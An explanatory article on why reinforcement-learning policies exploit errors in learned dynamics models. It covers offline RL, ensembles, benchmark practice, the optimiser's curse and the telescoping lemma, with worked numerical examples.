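# Why policies exploit learned dynamics models, and how pessimistic lower bounds are meant to stop them

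## What is a learned dynamics model, and why train a policy inside one?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. A dynamics model is a function that predicts how the program's surroundings, the *environment*, will respond to an action. It takes the current state and the action and outputs the next state, usually together with the reward. When nobody can write this function by hand, a neural network can learn it from recorded experience. The program can then practise in the learned model and apply what it has learned to the real system. A well-known weakness of this approach is *model exploitation*, in which the program gains predicted reward from errors in the model. Many of the proposed remedies make the model's predictions pessimistic, so that real performance is at least as good as predicted performance.

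### The basic terms, with a running robot

The half-cheetah, a standard test problem, is a simulated robot that runs in a two-dimensional vertical plane. Its *state* s is a list of numbers that describes the body's posture and motion, and its *action* a is a list of motor commands. In one common version, the state has 17 numbers and the action has 6 (*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2026). At every time step the robot receives a *reward* r(s,a), a single number. For one experiment, *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) sets the reward to the forward speed, capped at 3, minus a tenth of the squared size of the action, which encourages running and penalizes large motor commands. The *dynamics* T(s′|s,a) give the probability of each possible next state s′. A *policy* π(a|s) is a rule for acting that gives a probability distribution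 over actions for each state.

Together with a distribution of starting states and a *discount factor* γ, these make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action and not on anything earlier. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the weight of later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value. The *return* of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards:

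η(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

With γ = 0.99, a robot that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1−γ) = 100. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return for a robot that starts in state s. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the robot starts in s and takes action a first.

One can also compute the return by counting visits. The *occupancy measure* ρ(s,a) is the discounted number of times a policy visits each state-action pair, and it sums to 1/(1−γ) over all pairs. The return is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its reward. Suppose a policy runs well for ten steps, earning 3 at each, and then flips the robot onto its back, where it earns nothing from then on. With γ = 0.99, the running states account for about 9.6 of the 100 units of occupancy, and the states on its back account for the other 90.4. The return is about 28.7, compared with 300 for a policy that keeps running.

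### Learning from a fixed dataset

Ordinary, or *online*, reinforcement learning corrects wrong value estimates by trying actions. If the estimates wrongly favour a long lunge, the robot lunges, falls and collects a poor reward, and the next update lowers the estimate. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner can't make this correction, because it receives a static dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′) and must find the best policy it can without further contact with the environment (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). The policy or mixture of policies that collected the data is called the *behaviour policy*.

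Health care shows why anyone would accept such a restriction. The actions are tests and treatments, the dataset consists of patient histories, and the behaviour policy is whatever the physicians did. Levine and colleagues point out that letting a half-trained policy treat patients to see what happens would be unacceptable.

A learner that only imitates the behaviour policy takes few risks but is unlikely to improve on it. To do better, it has to act differently, which means answering what Levine and colleagues call counterfactual queries, or "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the robot had lunged in this state. If the dataset contains no similar lunges, the learner must extrapolate. *Coverage* is the extent to which a dataset contains the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Where coverage is poor, an estimate can be badly wrong and stay wrong until the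 end of training, because the learner collects no new data that could correct it.

### Fitting the model

A learned dynamics model predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, though its predictions can be wrong. Fitting one is ordinary supervised learning on the dataset, with the recorded states and actions as inputs and what followed as targets. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice, in which the network predicts the reward and the change in state, s′ − s, because consecutive states lie close together. Most implementations copy the rules for ending an episode, such as after a fall, from the true environment, which gives the learner knowledge that it would often lack in a real application.

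Most of these networks output a probability distribution, normally a Gaussian (bell curve) with a mean and a variance for each predicted number. For the half-cheetah that makes 23 numbers in and 36 out. Training follows *maximum likelihood*: it adjusts the network until the recorded outcomes are as probable as possible under its predictions. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, write out the quantity to minimise. For a single predicted number with mean μ and variance σ², each transition contributes

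(μ − s′)²/σ² + log σ²

The first term penalizes errors, more heavily when the predicted variance is small, and the second penalizes large variances. If the prediction misses by 2, the loss is 4.0 with a variance of 1, 2.4 with a variance of 4, and 4.6 with a variance of 100. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error, so the network learns how noisy the outcome is without noise labels.

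That variance captures only *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment itself, such as a foot that sometimes slips. No amount of data removes it. The variance doesn't capture *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and vanishes as the data grow without limit. A single network can therefore output a small variance in a region where it had no training data. Chua and colleagues warn that the predicted variance takes arbitrary values for inputs unlike the training data.

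The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an *ensemble*, several networks that learn the same task separately. Chua and colleagues trained five, each on its own version of the dataset. They made each version by drawing transitions at random with replacement until it was as long as the original, so some transitions appear more than once and others not at all. Where data are plentiful, the networks all fit much the same outcomes, so their predictions agree. Far from the data, nothing makes them agree, so disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. It is only an indirect sign, because all five networks can make the same mistake. Yu and colleagues trained seven networks and kept the five that best predicted 1,000 transitions held out from training.

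Putting the learned dynamics T̂ in place of the true dynamics T turns the true MDP, M, into a model MDP, M̂. Every policy then has two returns: η_M(π), which it would earn in reality, and η_M̂(π), which it earns in the model. How far these can differ depends on how far T̂ is from T, and the theory usually measures that with the *total variation distance*, half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions:

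D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

In a step with only two outcomes, a robot might stay upright with probability 0.9 and fall with probability 0.1, while the model predicts 0.7 and 0.3. The total variation distance is then ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, which is also the model's largest error in the probability of any event, here falling. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If the robot always lands in one spot, the distance is 1 whether the model puts all its probability on a spot a millimetre away or a metre away.

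### The training loop

The learned model could be used to simulate the robot's whole episode from the start, but small errors compound over a long simulation. Most current methods therefore follow a scheme from *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019), which replaces a few long simulations with many short ones. The offline version used by Yu and colleagues works as follows.

1. Train the ensemble on the dataset, once.
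2. Pick a state at random from the dataset.
3. Let the policy choose an action there. Pick one member of the ensemble at random and sample the next state and the reward from its prediction. Continue from the predicted state until k steps are complete. Such a simulated sequence is a *rollout*.
4. Store the synthetic transitions in a second dataset.
5. Draw a batch of transitions, mostly synthetic, and use it to update the value function and then the policy.
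6. Return to step 2, with the improved policy.

On the standard robot tasks, Yu and colleagues used rollouts of one or five steps and batches of 256 transitions, 5 per cent of them real. Janner and colleagues devised the scheme for online learning, where the policy also acts in the real environment and the model is retrained on the new data. In offline learning the policy collects no new data, so the model stays fixed after its initial training.

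Episodes in these tasks can last 1,000 steps, so a five-step rollout covers very little of the reward a policy will earn. The value function estimates the rest. Step 5 moves the estimate Q(s,a) towards the target r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state. This is called *bootstrapping* because the target itself contains an estimate (it is unrelated to the resampling of the same name that produces different datasets for an ensemble). The policy then shifts towards actions with higher Q. Yu and colleagues, like Janner and colleagues, used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for this that can also run without a model. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of k matters.

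### What practice in a model can gain

One reason to train a policy inside a learned model is that it can need far fewer steps on the real system. Janner and colleagues tested their online version on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and after 300,000 real steps it performed as well as soft actor-critic alone did after 3 million. Synthetic steps take computing time but don't wear out motors or endanger anyone, and in the offline setting the policy doesn't have to run on the real system until training is over.

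A policy trained inside a model may also find behaviour that the data do not contain. Some of this behaviour recombines what was recorded. If some recordings lead from A to B and others from B to C, a policy can learn to go from A to C. A model may also help a policy learn a new task, because the laws of motion stay the same when the goal changes. Yu and colleagues tested this with recordings of half-cheetahs that had learned to run. They rescored the recordings with a reward that added 15 times the robot's gain in height, to encourage jumping. Under the new reward, the best recorded episode earned 1,808.6 and the average one −1,022.6. Their method, MOPO, which adds a penalty for estimated model error to the loop above, reached 4,016.6. For this task they used random actions in the rollouts instead of the policy's own, because that worked better. The loop without a penalty averaged 2,971.4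 but varied widely between runs, and soft actor-critic without a model ended at −3,588.2.

The plain loop did worse in a second test. The recordings showed an ant running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded episode earned 2,311.9 on this task, while the plain loop earned 13.6 and the method with the penalty earned 2,530.9. At 60 degrees, the penalised method earned 840.5, less than half of what the best recording had earned. Training in a model can therefore produce a policy that does better than the recorded data, but how much better depends on the task and on how the method treats the model's errors.

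### D4RL, the common benchmark

Most results in this field are scores on D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark that pairs fixed datasets for learning with simulators for testing (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). It uses simulators because testing a new policy on a real system requires collecting new data, which is hard to standardise, and because statistical estimates of a policy's performance from old data were not yet reliable enough. The benchmark includes mazes, a robot hand, a kitchen, traffic and driving, but work on dynamics models has concentrated on three running robots: half-cheetah, the one-legged hopper and the two-legged walker2d. Each has several datasets, which differ in the skill of the behaviour policy.

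| Dataset type | Source of the data | Transitions for half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| random | an untrained policy with random settings | 1,000,000 |
| medium | one partly trained policy | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay (also "mixed") | everything recorded while training up to the medium level | 101,000 |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert and weaker data | 2,000,000 |

To compare robots with different reward scales, Fu and colleagues defined a *normalised score*:

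100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For the running robots, the expert is a soft actor-critic agent trained online. On half-cheetah, this expert earns 12,135, and a random policy earns about −280, as inferred from the published figures. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, earned 4,196.4 when trained on the medium dataset, so it scores 36.1. Scores can go above 100 or below 0. The raw figures are sums of rewards over an episode, without the discount used in the theory.

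*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that D4RL is still the default benchmark, although it depends on software that nobody maintains any more. Their replacement library, also called Minari, has its own running-robot datasets with stronger experts. Its half-cheetah expert gets 1.34 times the return of D4RL's, so a score of 100 represents a higher return in Minari than in D4RL, and the two sets of scores are not comparable.

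D4RL scores also make methods look better than they are. The obvious way to choose a method's settings, such as the rollout length, is to run the candidate policies in the simulator, which a truly offline learner could not do. Fu and colleagues therefore set some tasks aside for tuning and others for the final test. Jackson and colleagues found that many researchers still tune on the target task, and that the amount of tuning varies between papers and often goes unreported. Yu and colleagues, for example, tried several combinations of settings on each dataset and reported the best. A gap of a few points between two methods may therefore arise because one was tuned more than the other.

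## How does a policy come to exploit the model's errors?

Training raises a policy's return in the model, whether the extra return comes from better behaviour or from a wrong prediction. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a maze. A realistic route from start to goal takes seven steps, but the learned model lacks one of the maze's walls, and a route through that wall takes three. A policy trained in the model learns the three-step route, which fails in the real maze.

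### The mechanism, step by step

1. The model is accurate near its data and unreliable elsewhere. Fitting the recorded transitions puts no direct constraint on predictions for unfamiliar states and actions. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models on 500 transitions from a maze, the models predicted between 84 and 88 per cent of all transitions correctly, depending on the maze's size.
2. The errors have both signs. A model may leave out a wall that exists or add one that doesn't.
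3. Optimisation keeps the policies whose errors are flattering. A missing wall opens a shortcut, so the policy learns to use it. An invented wall lowers the predicted return of every route it blocks, so training drops those routes.
4. The changed policy visits stranger states. As it moves away from the behaviour policy, it reaches places with less data. Errors there are larger, and so are the gains from exploiting them.
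5. In offline learning, no new data correct the model, so the missing wall stays missing.

Testing the model on held-out data, the usual safeguard against overfitting, doesn't work well here because the held-out transitions also come from the behaviour policy. A model can predict these transitions accurately and still be wrong in the states that the new policy will visit. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, explain that supervised learning can guarantee good predictions only for states from the same distribution as the data, while policy optimisation steers towards areas where data are scarce.

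New data don't always break the cycle either. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how bad predictions can send an online learner to uninformative places, where the data it collects do little to improve the model, so the policy then trains on more bad predictions. But an online learner can also benefit from following the model's errors. Kurutach and colleagues tried several rules for deciding when to stop training the policy and collect more data. Stopping according to the policy's real performance was not the best rule, and they concluded that it was too cautious and left the model with poor data. A policy that follows the model's errors online at least visits places where the model needs correcting, but an offline learner loses this benefit because it can't collect new data.

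### How much selection inflates the prediction

The highest of many predicted scores tends to be too high, even if the model is right on average. Suppose 100 policies all have a true score of 50, and the model's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, so the highest predicted score will be about 50 + 2.5 × 10 = 75. With 10 policies it will be about 65, and with 1,000 about 82, although the chosen policy's true score is still 50.

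Decision analysts call this effect the *optimiser's curse*. It doesn't require errors to be normally distributed or independent, as long as each estimate is right on average. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the best policy, so on average it is at least as high as that policy's true score. The chosen policy's true score cannot be higher than that.

The effect is worse when some policies have larger errors than others. Suppose that 50 policies stay near the data, have a true score of 70, and have errors with a standard deviation of 2. Another 50 stray from the data, have a true score of 50, and have errors with a standard deviation of 20. The highest predicted score is about 74.5 in the first group and about 95 in the second. More than 99 times in 100, the overall winner comes from the second group. Adding the second group to the search therefore raises the winner's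 predicted score by about 20 points and lowers its true score by 20.

Selection can still help. Suppose the true scores of 100 policies vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the model's errors have the same standard deviation. The policy with the highest predicted score then has a prediction of about 85 and a true score of about 68, which is lower than predicted but much better than average. How much selection helps depends on how large the model's errors are compared with the real differences between policies.

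In practice, the errors are correlated because one model evaluates all the policies. Two similar policies visit nearly the same states, so the same mistakes raise both their predicted scores. If every pair of errors in the first example had a correlation of 0.9, the best of the 100 policies would have a predicted score of about 58 instead of 75. Trying many similar policies therefore inflates the best predicted score less than trying many different ones.

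However, shared errors are harder to detect. If the errors came from noisy measurements, a second test of the winner would give a score near 50 and reveal the mistake. A fixed model gives the same wrong answer again. Kurutach and colleagues tested policies from starting states not used in training, but found this insufficient because they were still evaluating the policies with the same model and its "consistent mistakes".

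A training algorithm also doesn't draw its policies at random. It repeatedly changes the policy in the direction that raises predicted return, whether the increase comes from a real improvement or a model error. The figure of 75 therefore illustrates the effect of selection but is not an estimate of its size in a real training run.

### Is exploitation avoidable?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by how the model ranks policies. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

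η_M(π) > η_M(π′) but η_M̂(π′) > η_M̂(π)

A model is exploitable if some policy π is better than another policy π′ in reality but worse in the model. A model that overestimates every policy by 10 points is not exploitable, because it still ranks them correctly. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that almost any imperfect model is exploitable. The exceptions are models that rank all policies in their true order, and cases in which every policy gets the same return in the model or in reality. The result also holds among only the policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best.

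The proof considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If one such change raises the return in the model but lowers the true return, the policies before and after it form a misranked pair. If no policy has such a change, the two returns rise and fall together, and the paper shows that the order of all policies must then be the same under both.

This proves that misranked pairs exist, but not that training will find one or that the loss will be large. To limit the size of the loss, the paper derives a *safe horizon*. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model and the true dynamics at any state and action. No two policies can then be in opposite orders by more than ε in both MDPs, provided that 1/(1−γ) is at most

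H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with δ = 0.01 is safe up to a horizon of 11, or a discount factor of about 0.91. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 and δ would have to be about 0.0001. A learned model is unlikely to meet that requirement, because δ is the worst error anywhere, including places without data. The guarantee is therefore little use for the long tasks on which people usually train robots, although a model that doesn't meet the requirement may still work well.

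### Compounding error and value overestimation

Compounding error can make a model's predictions wrong even if nobody optimises a policy in the model. Each predicted state in a rollout is the input for the next prediction, so an early mistake can put the simulated robot somewhere the real one would never be. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake, about 5 per cent of five-step rollouts contain one, and about 63 per cent of 100-step rollouts do. Such errors can make the predicted return too high or too low, even for the behaviour policy. Exploitation makes it too high, because optimisation favours policies whose predicted returns are raised by the model's errors. A single wrong step can be enough, as with the missing wall.

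Long rollouts also give a policy more chances to reach states where the model is wrong. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) uses one rule for this problem and another for uncertainty that builds up over a rollout. The first rule ends a rollout when the model is too uncertain about the current state and action, which suggests that the rollout has left the data. The second ends it when the total uncertainty since the start is too high, which can happen even if the rollout stays near the data throughout. The paper illustrates the build-up with a one-dimensional random walk, where there is no policy to exploit the model. Rollouts that pick a random ensemble member at each step still make the walk look much more random than it is.

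Value overestimation can occur without a dynamics model. A policy tends to choose the action with the highest estimated return, Q. If ten actions are all worth 50 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will be about 65. Bootstrapping then uses this inflated estimate in the target for the previous state, so the error spreads. Yu and colleagues write that ordinary methods generally fail offline because their Q-values are badly wrong for actions outside the data. Because methods with a dynamics model usually learn a value function too, a policy that does well in training and badly in reality may have exploited the model, the value function or both.

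### Early observations

Researchers knew of the problem before they settled on a name for it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces the related terms "model bias" and "compounding error" to control theory and reports that "model exploitation" became a standard term only after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and Janner and colleagues in 2019.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a video game. The player dodges fireballs shot by monsters and scores one point for every time step survived, up to 2,100. For training data, the researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, then trained networks to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the player dies. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for a policy that survived as long as possible in the model. In early experiments, it found one that moved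 so that the monsters never fired during some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy's movements could make it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that ways of manipulating the model were easier to find because the policy's inputs included the model's hidden state, the internal memory it uses to generate the next frame.

They made the tricks harder to find by raising the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's predictions are. For each temperature, they trained a policy in the model and then tested it in the real game.

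| Temperature | Mean score in the model | Mean score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the game, so the policies from the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. The first row is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks, because at that temperature the monsters in the model didn't fire whatever the player did. Almost any policy would have scored close to the maximum, so the search didn't have to find a weakness. The row for temperature 1.00 is better evidence, since the monsters did fire and the score was still about a quarter lower in the real game. At 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the policy scored higher in the real game than in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber identified that temperature as the best by testing in the real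 game, which an offline learner couldn't do.

Kurutach and colleagues trained a policy in a single learned model of Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, and tracked its predicted and real performance. By the end of a round of training, predicted performance had risen while real performance had fallen. They then replaced the single model with an ensemble. Each simulated step used a randomly chosen member. A round of training ended, after a short grace period, once fewer than 70 per cent of the members predicted an improvement. Results improved as the ensemble grew from 1 model to 5, 10 and 20, most noticeably on the half-cheetah and ant robots.

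The selection calculation helps explain why several models are better than one. If five models had independent errors, averaging their estimates would reduce the standard deviation of the error from 10 to about 4.5, and the best of 100 equal policies would have a predicted score of about 61 instead of 75. The benefit is smaller in practice because the models learn from the same data and share some errors. It also depends on how the models are combined. When Kurutach and colleagues used the mean or median of the predicted next states, the policy still overfitted, and performance on half-cheetah fell in later rounds. Picking a random model at every step was the most reliable method they tried, since it keeps the policy from relying on any one model's errors for a whole episode.

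These experiments on simulated robots were online. In *MOReL*, Kidambi and colleagues (2020) ran an offline test on hopper, half-cheetah, walker2d and ant. For each robot, a partly trained policy supplied a million recorded steps. They fitted a model to these steps, trained a new policy in it without any safeguard, and tracked its performance in the real environment during training. At first, this worked about as well as BCQ and BEAR, two earlier offline methods that use no dynamics model and keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. On hopper, half-cheetah and walker2d, however, performance could drop quickly after a few hundred policy updates. Kidambi and colleagues note that badly coordinated actions can make these robots fall over.

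Stopping training at the peak would have kept a good policy, but an offline learner can't detect the peak because it appears only in real performance. The published curves for unguarded training don't include predicted returns, so they don't directly show that the model overestimated the policy. Kidambi and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing this training with a guarded version on the same data. When they changed the model so that entering unfamiliar regions ended the episode with a low reward, performance rose almost steadily and didn't collapse.

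In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) trained policies without a penalty for 500 iterations and compared each policy's predicted return with its true return. They called a policy exploitative if the model significantly overestimated its return, and selected rollouts from the five worst cases. At every step, they set the real simulator to the rollout's state, applied the same action and compared the result with the model's prediction. This measures the error of each prediction separately, without the effects of compounding. They chose extreme cases to test penalties, so their experiment doesn't show how common exploitation is.

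Some policies trained or planned with a model show little sign of exploiting its errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found small differences between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing upright, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper says this is probably because the model predicts only a short way ahead and the controller replans at every step, which can compensate for wrong predictions. It also warns that models of other tasks may be less accurate. Short rollouts may also help explain why, in tests by Yu and colleagues, training in a model without a penalty did much better than soft actor-critic alone, even when they replaced the ensemble with a single network.

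## How far can the return in the model differ from the true return?

The *telescoping lemma* expresses the difference between a policy's return in the model and its true return as an exact sum of contributions from the model's individual errors. The formula contains the true value function, which a learner doesn't know, so theorists replace that part with upper bounds based on how far the learned dynamics are from the true ones.

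### A two-action example

A robot starts in a state with reward 0 and takes a single action, which moves it permanently to one of two states. The reward at every step is 1 in the state Good and 0 in the state Bad. With γ = 0.9, Good has a value of 1/(1−0.9) = 10 and Bad has a value of 0.

The robot can choose between two actions. The dataset contains many examples of the *known* action, and the model correctly predicts that it leads to Good with probability 0.6. The dataset contains no examples of the *unseen* action. The model predicts that it leads to Good with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.3. Rewards start one step after the action, so each return is 0.9 × 10 × the probability of reaching Good.

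| Action | Probability of Good in the model | True probability of Good | Return in the model | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| known | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| unseen | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 2.7 |

A policy trained in the model learns to take the unseen action. The model overestimates that policy's return by 5.4, and the robot's true return is 2.7, when it could have been 5.4.

### The telescoping lemma and its proof

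Yu and colleagues state the lemma for a true MDP and a model MDP that have the same rewards and starting states but different dynamics. For a policy π, let V be its true value function, and define

G(s,a) = E[V(s′)] with s′ drawn from T̂(s,a) − E[V(s′)] with s′ drawn from T(s,a)

G(s,a) is the change in expected value when one transition follows the model and everything after it follows the true dynamics. The lemma is

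η_M̂(π) − η_M(π) = γ Σ ρ̂(s,a) G(s,a)

where ρ̂ is the policy's occupancy measure in the model and the sum runs over all states and actions.

In the example, the model is wrong only about the unseen action in the starting state. The expected value of the next state is 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the model and 0.3 × 10 = 3 in reality, so G = 6. The policy visits the starting state once, so that state's occupancy is 1. The lemma therefore gives a gap of 0.9 × 1 × 6 = 5.4, as in the table.

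The proof switches from the true dynamics to the model one transition at a time.

1. Let W_j be the expected return of an episode in which the first j transitions follow the model and all later ones follow the true dynamics. Then W₀ is the true return. As j grows, W_j approaches the return in the model, because discounting makes the remaining steps count for less and less.
2. The gap is therefore (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + … Every term except the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses like a telescope.
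3. W_j and W_{j+1} both follow the model as far as the state s_j, so they include the same expected rewards up to and including step j. They differ in the next transition, which follows the true dynamics in W_j and the model in W_{j+1}. After that, both follow the true dynamics, so the rest of the episode is worth γ^{j+1} V(s_{j+1}).
4. Hence W_{j+1} − W_j = γ^{j+1} E[G(s_j,a_j)], averaged over the states and actions that the policy reaches after j steps in the model.
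5. Adding up these differences and taking out one factor of γ leaves each G(s,a) multiplied by the discounted number of visits to (s,a) in the model, which is the occupancy ρ̂(s,a).

The proof makes no approximation, so the lemma is an equality and holds however large the errors are.

It descends from the *simulation lemma* in Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), which studied how often a learner has to try each action before it can plan with its model. For an environment with N states, the lemma guarantees that the model predicts every policy's return over T steps to within a fixed margin if the error in each transition probability is small enough. The permitted error is inversely proportional to the square of N × T × the largest possible T-step return. If the task becomes ten times longer and the largest return also grows tenfold, each probability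 has to be 10,000 times more accurate. Because the permitted error depends on N, this version is also useless for a robot whose state is a list of continuous numbers.

Later authors often use the name "simulation lemma" for the exact formula too. In lecture slides for a University of Washington course, Jamieson writes it in matrix form as

Q − Q̂ = γ (I − γP̂)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V

where P and P̂ are tables of the true and learned transition probabilities. The inverse matrix counts discounted visits in the model, and (P − P̂)V is −G. The sign changes because this version subtracts the model's value from the true one.

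### Which errors count

The lemma weights each error by how often the policy visits that state and action *in the model*. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge and the model gives it no chance of falling. The model's predictions about what happens after a fall then don't affect the gap, because the policy never falls in the model. The missed fall itself still counts in full, because at each step along the ledge G compares the value of staying up with the true average value, which includes the value lost in a fall.

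This weighting suits offline learning because a learner can run any policy in the model and count its visits without touching the real system. *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2018) proved a mirrored version, which Yu and colleagues adapted. It weights errors by visits in the true environment and measures them with the model's value function. Both versions give the same gap, but they require different knowledge. An online learner can estimate the mirrored version because it can sample real visits and compute values in the model. An offline learner can't sample a new policy's real visits. It can sample the visits needed for Yu and colleagues' version, but it lacks the true value function, which that version also requires.

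An error affects the predicted return only if it also changes the expected value of the next state. Suppose that Good consists of two rooms that both pay 1 forever, and that the model always predicts the wrong room. The predicted and true distributions never overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, but G is 0 and the predicted return is correct. Luo and colleagues conclude that a model needs high accuracy in critical positions and can make bigger mistakes in states that matter little for reward. They also point out that the size of an error measured by value doesn't depend on how the state is written down. Recording a position in millimetres instead of metres multiplies the numerical distance between two positions by 1,000 but leaves their values unchanged.

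Because G can be positive or negative, errors can also cancel. If the model overestimates the next state's value by 2 in one place and underestimates it by 2 in another, and the policy visits both equally often, the two errors add nothing to the gap. Training tends to reduce this cancellation because it moves the policy towards places where G is positive.

### Bounding G with total variation distance

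Computing G requires the policy's true value function, which is roughly what the learner is trying to find. Yu and colleagues therefore replace G with the worst case over a set of functions that must include the true value function. A smaller set gives a tighter bound but requires a stronger assumption about that function.

The mildest assumption is that rewards have known limits. If every reward lies between 0 and r_max, every value lies between 0 and r_max/(1−γ). Let D be the total variation distance between T̂(s,a) and T(s,a). The two distributions agree on all but a share D of their probability. At worst, the model puts that share on the best possible state when it belongs on the worst possible one, so

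|G(s,a)| ≤ D × r_max/(1−γ)

For the unseen action, D is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6 and the limit is 0.6 × 10 = 6. This equals the true G because Good and Bad happen to have the highest and lowest possible values.

If rewards can be negative, with |r| ≤ r_max, values range from −r_max/(1−γ) to r_max/(1−γ). This range is twice as wide, so the limit doubles to 2D × r_max/(1−γ). Yu and colleagues also allow negative rewards but give the limit without the factor of 2. Their formula is correct under their main definition of total variation distance, which is the largest difference in expectation over functions with values between −1 and 1. This equals the full summed difference between the distributions, which is twice the distance D used here. Their appendix, however, equates total variation distance with the largest difference in the probability of any event, which is D itself. Combining that definition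 with their formula gives a limit that is too small by a factor of 2.

If the reward in the example's Bad state is −1 at every step instead of 0, the value of Bad is −10. The expected value of the next state after the unseen action is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 in the model and 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 in reality, so G = 12. The corrected formula gives 12, but without the factor of 2 it gives 6, which is too low.

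For rewards between 0 and 1, *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) bounds the gap by 2γ/(1−γ)² times the average total variation distance over the policy's visits in the model. The argument above gives γ/(1−γ)² for the same case, so the published bound is valid but looser than necessary. Comparing such bounds requires checking the range of the rewards, the definition of the distance, and whether the visits sum to 1 or to 1/(1−γ).

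### Bounding G with Wasserstein distance

Total variation distance ignores how far apart two outcomes are. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) therefore prefer the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In their example, the environment moves a point left or right at random by a distance c₁, and the model does the same with a distance c₂, so the Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|.

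Using it requires a *Lipschitz* value function, which means that there is a constant L such that

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

Moving probability by an average distance of W then changes the expected value by at most L × W, so |G(s,a)| ≤ L × W. Suppose a robot always lands in one spot, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99. If the model's prediction is a millimetre off, the total variation limit on G is 100, the largest possible value, while the Wasserstein limit with L = 10 per metre is 0.01. If the prediction is a metre off, the total variation limit is still 100 and the Wasserstein limit is 10.

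L is hard to know. Yu and colleagues write that one generally can't verify the Lipschitz assumption offline, and they prefer total variation distance unless one has prior knowledge about the environment. At the edge of a drop, two positions a millimetre apart can have very different values, which makes L enormous or infinite. Luo and colleagues make the assumption about the model's value function instead, and suggest that training could penalize violations of it. They acknowledge that even real environments don't always satisfy the assumption.

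Their bound depends on the distance between the predicted and true next states, which suggests fitting models by minimising that distance rather than the usual squared distance. They compared the two on five simulated robots, and the policies trained with the squared distance did significantly worse on four.

### How the gap grows with the horizon

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the total variation distance is at most δ at every state and action. Each G is then at most δ/(1−γ), and the visits sum to 1/(1−γ), so the lemma gives

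|η_M̂(π) − η_M(π)| ≤ γδ/(1−γ)²

The horizon 1/(1−γ) appears twice in the formula because a longer task gives the model more chances to be wrong and lets each error affect more future reward. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the formula allows a gap of 99 when the highest possible return is 100, so it guarantees almost nothing about a model that misplaces only 1 per cent of the probability at each step.

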